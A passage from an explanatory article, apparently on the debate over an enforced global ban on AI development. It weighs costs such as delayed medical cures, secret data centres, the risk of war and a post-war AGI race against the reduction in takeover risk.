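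A ban also has drawbacks not shown in the table. Some readers hoped that AI would help researchers cure ageing. One argued that, if a cure required AI, a 30-year ban would lead to between 1.9 and 3.8 billion more deaths. Others doubted that a pause would make AI much safer, because engineers usually learn from systems they have built and seen fail. Supporters replied that governments need time to agree on rules and set up inspections, even if technical research goes slowly.

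The table also assumes that the ban would halve the danger. A government that expected airstrikes might move its data centres underground or build them in secret, and would then be less likely to share safety research or report accidents. If a strike led to a war, the surviving powers might race to build AGI before their enemies recovered. The chance of takeover could rise along with the chance of war, and the strike would then be unjustified no matter how much weight was given to each risk.

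Another objection to risking war on the grounds that humanity would recover is that a war would only postpone the danger from AI, unless the survivors' descendants handled it better than we would. This objection applies much less to a ban that governments enforce without a war, which is the outcome Yudkowsky wants.

Each government would also make the decision based on its own estimate of the danger from AI. If any of the nine nuclear-armed states could attack a data centre, the most alarmed one would probably act first. Even if the other eight were right that the danger was small, their people would still have to live through the war.
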